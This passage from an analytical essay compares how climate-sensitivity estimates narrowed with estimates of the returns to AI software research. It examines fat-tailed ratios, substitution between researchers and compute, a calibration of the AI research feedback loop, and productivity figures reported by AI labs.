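| IPCC, 2007 | 2 to 4.5 °C | 0.40 to 0.73 |
| IPCC, 2013 | 1.5 to 4.5 °C | 0.20 to 0.73 |
| Sherwood and colleagues, 2020 | 2.6 to 3.9 °C | 0.54 to 0.69 |
| IPCC, 2021 | 2.5 to 4 °C | 0.52 to 0.70 |

Roe and Baker's worked example gives a 20% chance that sensitivity exceeds 5 °C. The IPCC's very likely range leaves about a 5% chance, if the remaining probability is split evenly above and below the range. The panel has only medium confidence in the 5 °C limit because it could not rule out higher values.

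### How independent evidence cut the upper tail

Sherwood and colleagues combined three kinds of evidence: the physics of each feedback, which Roe and Baker also used; the warming since the nineteenth century; and ancient climates, above all the coldest part of the last ice age, about 20,000 years ago.

A sensitivity below 2 °C is hard to reconcile with any of the three lines of evidence, and the ice age provides the strongest evidence against high values. Large ice sheets and low carbon dioxide reduced the energy the planet kept. If sensitivity were well above 4.5 °C, the planet should have become colder than the geological evidence indicates. Recent warming constrains high values less, partly because the cooling from aerosols is uncertain.

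The evidence from feedbacks alone has hardly improved since 2007. Sherwood and colleagues' feedback estimate corresponds to an f of about 0.59 with a spread of 0.14, against Roe and Baker's 0.65 with a spread of 0.13. Combining sources of evidence narrowed the estimate of f, since a value stays plausible only if it is consistent with every source. If several independent estimates have normally distributed errors with the same spread, the combined spread is that spread divided by the square root of the number of estimates. The table shows the effect for a mean f of 0.60.

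| Independent estimates with σ = 0.14 | Combined σ | Above 4.5 °C | Above 8 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 | 17% | 3.7% |
| 2 | 0.10 | 9% | 0.6% |
| 3 | 0.08 | 5% | 0.1% |

Sherwood and colleagues' 90% range implies a σ of about 0.08, which is what three equally precise estimates would give, although their three sources differ in precision. Strictly, the tail index is still 1 in every row, but the probability density at f = 1 is about 2,000 times lower with three estimates than with one, so the power law no longer matters in practice.

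Roe and Baker were therefore right that studying feedbacks one by one would not narrow the range of climate sensitivity much, but they wrongly expected the same of climate research as a whole. Researchers had other ways of finding out how the planet responds.

The new range still depends on judgements. When Sherwood and colleagues tested other assumptions, including a prior that is flat in sensitivity, the ends of their 90% range moved as low as 2.0 °C and as high as 5.7 °C. *Objectively combining climate sensitivity evidence* (Nicholas Lewis, 2022) revised their data and statistical method and found a likely range of 1.75 to 2.7 °C.

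More recent evidence points in both directions. In *Last Glacial Maximum pattern effects reduce climate sensitivity estimates*, Vincent Cooper and colleagues (2024) found that the ice sheets changed the pattern of sea temperatures, which made the ice-age planet respond more strongly than today's warming planet will. Correcting for this lowers the 90% range to 2.1 to 4.1 °C. In *Observed trend in Earth energy imbalance may provide a constraint for low climate sensitivity models*, Gunnar Myhre and colleagues (2025) compared climate models with satellite measurements of the Earth's energy imbalance, which has grown since 2001. They report that models with a low sensitivity, especially below 2.5 °C, fail to reproduce the trend.

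James Hansen and colleagues (2025) argue for a sensitivity of about 4.5 °C in *Global Warming Has Accelerated*. They think aerosols had been offsetting more of the greenhouse warming than the IPCC assumes, and that cleaner ship fuel has begun to reduce this offset since 2020. Most assessments give a lower sensitivity. If Hansen and colleagues are right, the mean of f is 0.73, and even with a spread of only 0.08 the chance of exceeding 8 °C is about 7%. That is slightly more than in Roe and Baker's example, so the thin tail in estimates from the 2020s depends as much on their central value as on how closely they agree.

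### Estimates of r by field

The simplest estimate of r divides the growth rate of a technology by the growth rate of the research effort behind it. This is exact if both have grown exponentially for a long time. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) illustrates it with the US economy, where productivity grew by 1.41% a year from 1948 to 2014 while research effort grew by 5.15% a year. The ratio is 0.27, so each doubling of research effort produced about a quarter of a doubling in productivity.

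The main difficulty in estimating r is choosing what to measure. Nobody observes software efficiency directly, and its growth depends on the task and the size of the system. Research effort is also hard to measure. For chess programs, one could count only the people who work on the leading programs or everyone who works on game-playing software, and in a new field the narrower group grows much faster. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that the staff of leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year. If software efficiency tripled each year, measuring research effort by staff alone would give an r of 1.6 with staff doubling and 1.0 with staff tripling.

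Forethought's March 2025 report collects estimates for several kinds of software from Epoch AI, the research organisation where Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho worked. The table also includes the US economy for comparison.

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| US productivity | 0.25 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan under fixed constraints) | 1.1 |
| Computer vision | 1.4 |
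| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logical formulas | 3.5 |

The computer vision figure is the closest of these to today's AI research. Its 90% range is 0.8 to 2.4, which does not account for the possibility that the number of researchers in the field is a poor measure of effort. Forethought also roughly estimated a figure of about 4 for algorithms in general, by dividing a median improvement of 28% a year by the roughly 7% annual growth in US programming jobs and computer science degrees. It advises treating this estimate with great caution.

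The March report gives a guess of about 1 to 4 for r in AI software, lowered to between 0.5 and 2 for a world in which computing power stops growing. Forethought's August 2025 paper, which uses r in its simulation, shows how it derives its median of 1.2, starting from computer vision.

| Adjustment | Reason | r afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | Training efficiency in computer vision | 1.4 |
| Multiply by 2 | More efficient training also makes systems more able | 2.8 |
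| Multiply by 1.45 | Improvements after training, such as fine-tuning and better prompts | 4 |
| Multiply by 0.75 | The number of experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Multiply by 9/16 | No new scales of hardware with fresh easy discoveries | 1.7 |
| Subtract 0.5 | Returns fall as software approaches its limits | 1.2 |

The factor of 9/16 is the ratio of two measured doubling times for efficiency in image recognition. Epoch found 9 months, and OpenAI, which held the required performance fixed, found 16 months. The final step assumes three more tenfold improvements in software by 2030, so r would be higher if full automation came earlier.

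Each adjustment is large enough to move r across its critical value, or close to it. Forethought's factor of 2 for better abilities lies between 1.7, from small machine-learning experiments, and 2.5, from studies of human productivity. With 1.7, the final estimate would be 1.0. With no adjustment for abilities it would be 0.6, and without the factor of 9/16 it would be 2.1. These three figures treat the last step as the 30% reduction it amounts to. The paper's range of 0.4 to 3.6 allows for an error of a factor of three in either direction, a margin based on judgement rather than statistics.

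### A ratio with its own fat tail

The parameter r is λ divided by β, and dividing by an uncertain number can create a fat tail without any feedback. Erdil and colleagues ran into this problem when they fitted λ and β together on the US data. Their estimates were 1.33 for λ and 5.42 for β, with standard errors of about 0.8 and 2.5. They then refitted the model to 100 resampled versions of the data to see how much r varied. The best estimate of r was 0.245, with a standard error of 17.4 that they say "should really be infinite".

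The reason is the same as for extreme warming, with β in place of 1 − f. If p(0) is the probability density of β at zero, then

chance that r exceeds y ≈ p(0) × λ/y

The tail index is 1, so r has neither a finite mean nor a finite standard error. For an example closer to AI, suppose that λ is fixed at Forethought's median of 0.3 and that β is normally distributed around Forethought's median of 0.25 with a standard error of 0.1. Then r has a 4% chance of exceeding 3.6 (the top of Forethought's range), a 0.8% chance of exceeding 10 and a 0.05% chance of exceeding 100. There is also a 0.6% chance that β is negative, which would mean that discoveries get easier as software improves.

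The tail of r is mostly harmless, unlike the tail of warming. On fixed computing power, the acceleration depends on λ − β, and raising r from 10 to 100 by lowering β only raises λ − β from 0.27 to 0.297. The average of λ − β is meaningful, unlike the average of r.

A little outside knowledge can also remove the tail. In the US data, the extreme ratios came from the 6 of 100 resamples in which λ was negative, which would mean that more research slows progress. When Erdil and colleagues excluded these resamples, the standard error of r fell from 17.4 to 0.056.

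A harder problem is that steady growth reveals only the ratio of λ to β. US productivity and research effort rose together so closely (correlation 0.974) that the 67 yearly observations carry about as much information on λ and β separately as 3 independent ones. Erdil and colleagues could not exclude a λ of zero at the usual level of statistical significance, and they conclude that the data give only weak evidence that measured research effort affected productivity at all.

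Takeoff speed depends on λ as well as r. With r at 1.2, fixed computing power and an initial speed of 3, the blow-up time is 6.7 years for λ = 0.3 and 3.3 years for λ = 0.6. No amount of data from a period of steady growth could distinguish the two cases.

### Whether thinking can replace experiments

The estimates of r for AI also assume that AI researchers can make up for a fixed supply of experiments. Whitfill and Wu tried to measure this from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They looked at how much more computing power the companies used per employee as its price fell relative to wages.

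Their basic model gives an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, and their alternative model, based on large experiments, gives −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra thinking is useless without extra experiments. The two results differ because the price of computing power fell steeply relative to wages, while the price of one large experiment rose faster than wages as the largest systems grew.

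The data cannot settle which model is right. Whitfill and Wu did not observe how much computing power each company used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of the computing power used for training, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. If the true fraction was constant, an error in it would not distort the estimates, but if it changed, both could be distorted. The assumption matters most in the alternative model, where it fixes the number of large experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite a different estimate for OpenAI in the same year, in which experiments used 90% of research and development computing power and final training runs used 10%. The two estimates may rest on different definitions of research, but the gap between them shows how uncertain the fraction is.

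Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill therefore argue for experiments in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). A company could give its teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power and compare their progress. Cunningham and colleagues call this informative but expensive. They suggest cutting the cost by using AI labour in place of human labour, or asking managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

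The question about doubling would probably not work. The table shows how much research effort rises when the number of researchers grows and computing power stays the same, if both inputs start with equal weight.

| Elasticity of substitution | Effort with 2 times the researchers | With 10 times | With 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (poor substitutes) | 1.33 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 3.2 | 10 |
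| 2 (good substitutes) | 1.46 | 4.3 | 30 |

A manager would have to distinguish a 33% gain from a 46% gain to identify the elasticity. The answers differ clearly only for increases of tenfold or more, which AI labour would bring but no manager has experienced.

The elasticity of substitution can be inferred from the effect of a tenfold change in one input only if the weight of each input is known. In interviews for the scenario *AI 2027*, which Forethought cites, AI researchers thought a tenfold cut in computing power would slow them by 40%. This fits an elasticity of 0.5 if computing power has a weight of 7%, 1 if the weight is 22%, and 2 if it is 33%.

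### A calibration of the whole loop

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the strength of the present feedback loop as a product of three factors, rather than estimating the exponents separately. They put r at 1, because algorithms and research effort both seem to have grown about threefold a year. They put the response of capability to better algorithms at 6.5, based on the historical relation between training compute and the Epoch Capabilities Index. The third factor is the rise in research productivity for each additional point on the index. It has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 15%, because the product has to exceed one.

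The estimate of the actual figure is based on a survey in which Anthropic's staff reported being about four times as productive with Claude. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out when AI still added almost nothing to productivity. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. Because the condition is a product, the loop strength is the ratio of the actual figure to the threshold, which is 0.6 with rounded figures and 0.56 without rounding.

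This result depends heavily on the inputs. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, and technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Hans Gundlach and colleagues estimate algorithmic progress at 1.5-fold a year for small systems, while Anson Ho estimates tenfold for all kinds of improvement. The table shows the loop strength recalculated for these values, with research effort still growing threefold a year.

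| Yearly improvement in algorithms | Productivity gain of 1.4 times | 2 times | 4 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| 3-fold | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| 10-fold | 0.29 | 0.59 | 1.18 |

Only the bottom right cell, which combines the highest estimate of each input, exceeds the critical value. At tenfold progress, the threshold falls to about 7% per point, below the 9% that Cunningham and colleagues calculate.

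Correcting some errors would lower every figure in the table. For example, staff time is only part of research effort, so a fourfold gain in people's productivity raises the total by less. Correcting one important error would raise the figures, because 9% is an average over more than a year of rapid change. If productivity had doubled over the last 4 of the 16 points, it would have grown 19% per point over that stretch, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the figure to be rising. In a note for METR, two of them, Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, call the calibration "very loose and meant to be a first draft" and say they cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

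#### What the laboratories report

AI companies published several figures about their own work in 2026, which outsiders cannot check. Cunningham and colleagues list these alongside the fourfold gain:

- Anthropic reports that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.
- Anthropic also compared choices in AI research made by people and by Claude. Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025.
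- OpenAI reports that the share of its research computing power devoted to internal AI coding grew 100-fold in the six months to July 2026.

All three point to a stronger loop, but none of them measures its strength. More lines of code may not mean proportionally more discoveries. OpenAI's share rose a hundredfold, so it must have been at most 1% at the start of the period, and it could still be small now.

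OpenAI's figure might imply a lower r. If AI coding had a weight of 5% in research effort (an invented figure) and kept growing 100-fold every six months, total effort would grow about 4.5-fold a year instead of threefold. r would then be about 0.7 instead of 1, unless algorithmic progress also sped up. Rapid growth in AI's contribution changes both the numerator and the denominator of r, just when an estimate is most useful.

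Cunningham and colleagues published a list of data that companies could share to reduce this uncertainty. They most want to know how fast algorithms are improving inside the companies, how research spending is divided between people, data, experiments and running AI systems that do research, and what share of technical advances AI produces. They would also like a randomised trial of how much a more capable model raises productivity, since surveys record only how much people believe it does.

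### Would a narrower range help?

Better data on climate sensitivity reduced the estimated chance of extreme warming because the estimates of f centre well below one. Forethought's estimates of r centre at 1.2, just above the critical value. The table shows the effect of narrowing the range of r while keeping its median fixed. It spreads r evenly on a logarithmic scale, as Forethought's paper does, and includes a second median of 0.9 to allow for a modest error in the adjustments.

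| Size of the possible error in r | Range around 1.2 | Chance that r exceeds 1 | Range around 0.9 | Chance that r exceeds 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factor of 3 | 0.4 to 3.6 | 58% | 0.3 to 2.7 | 45% |
| Factor of 2 | 0.6 to 2.4 | 63% | 0.45 to 1.8 | 42% |
| Factor of 1.5 | 0.8 to 1.8 | 72% | 0.6 to 1.35 | 37% |

Narrowing the range of r around 1.2 makes acceleration more likely. But it would remove the most extreme cases with fixed computing power, because the chance that r exceeds 2 falls from 27% in the first row to zero in the last.

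When computing power is growing, narrowing the range of r can fatten the tail, because the chance of a very high gain depends on how much probability lies just below r = 1. The chance of a finite gain above 10 is 4.8% if r ranges from 0.4 to 3.6 and 13% if it ranges from 0.8 to 1.8, since the narrower range puts more probability near r = 1. In the climate case, narrowing the range of f thinned the tail because it moved probability away from f = 1.

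If the median estimate of r is 1.2, researchers would have to know r to within about 20% to be sure it is above one. Before Forethought's adjustments, the 90% range for computer vision allows for an error of about 70%.
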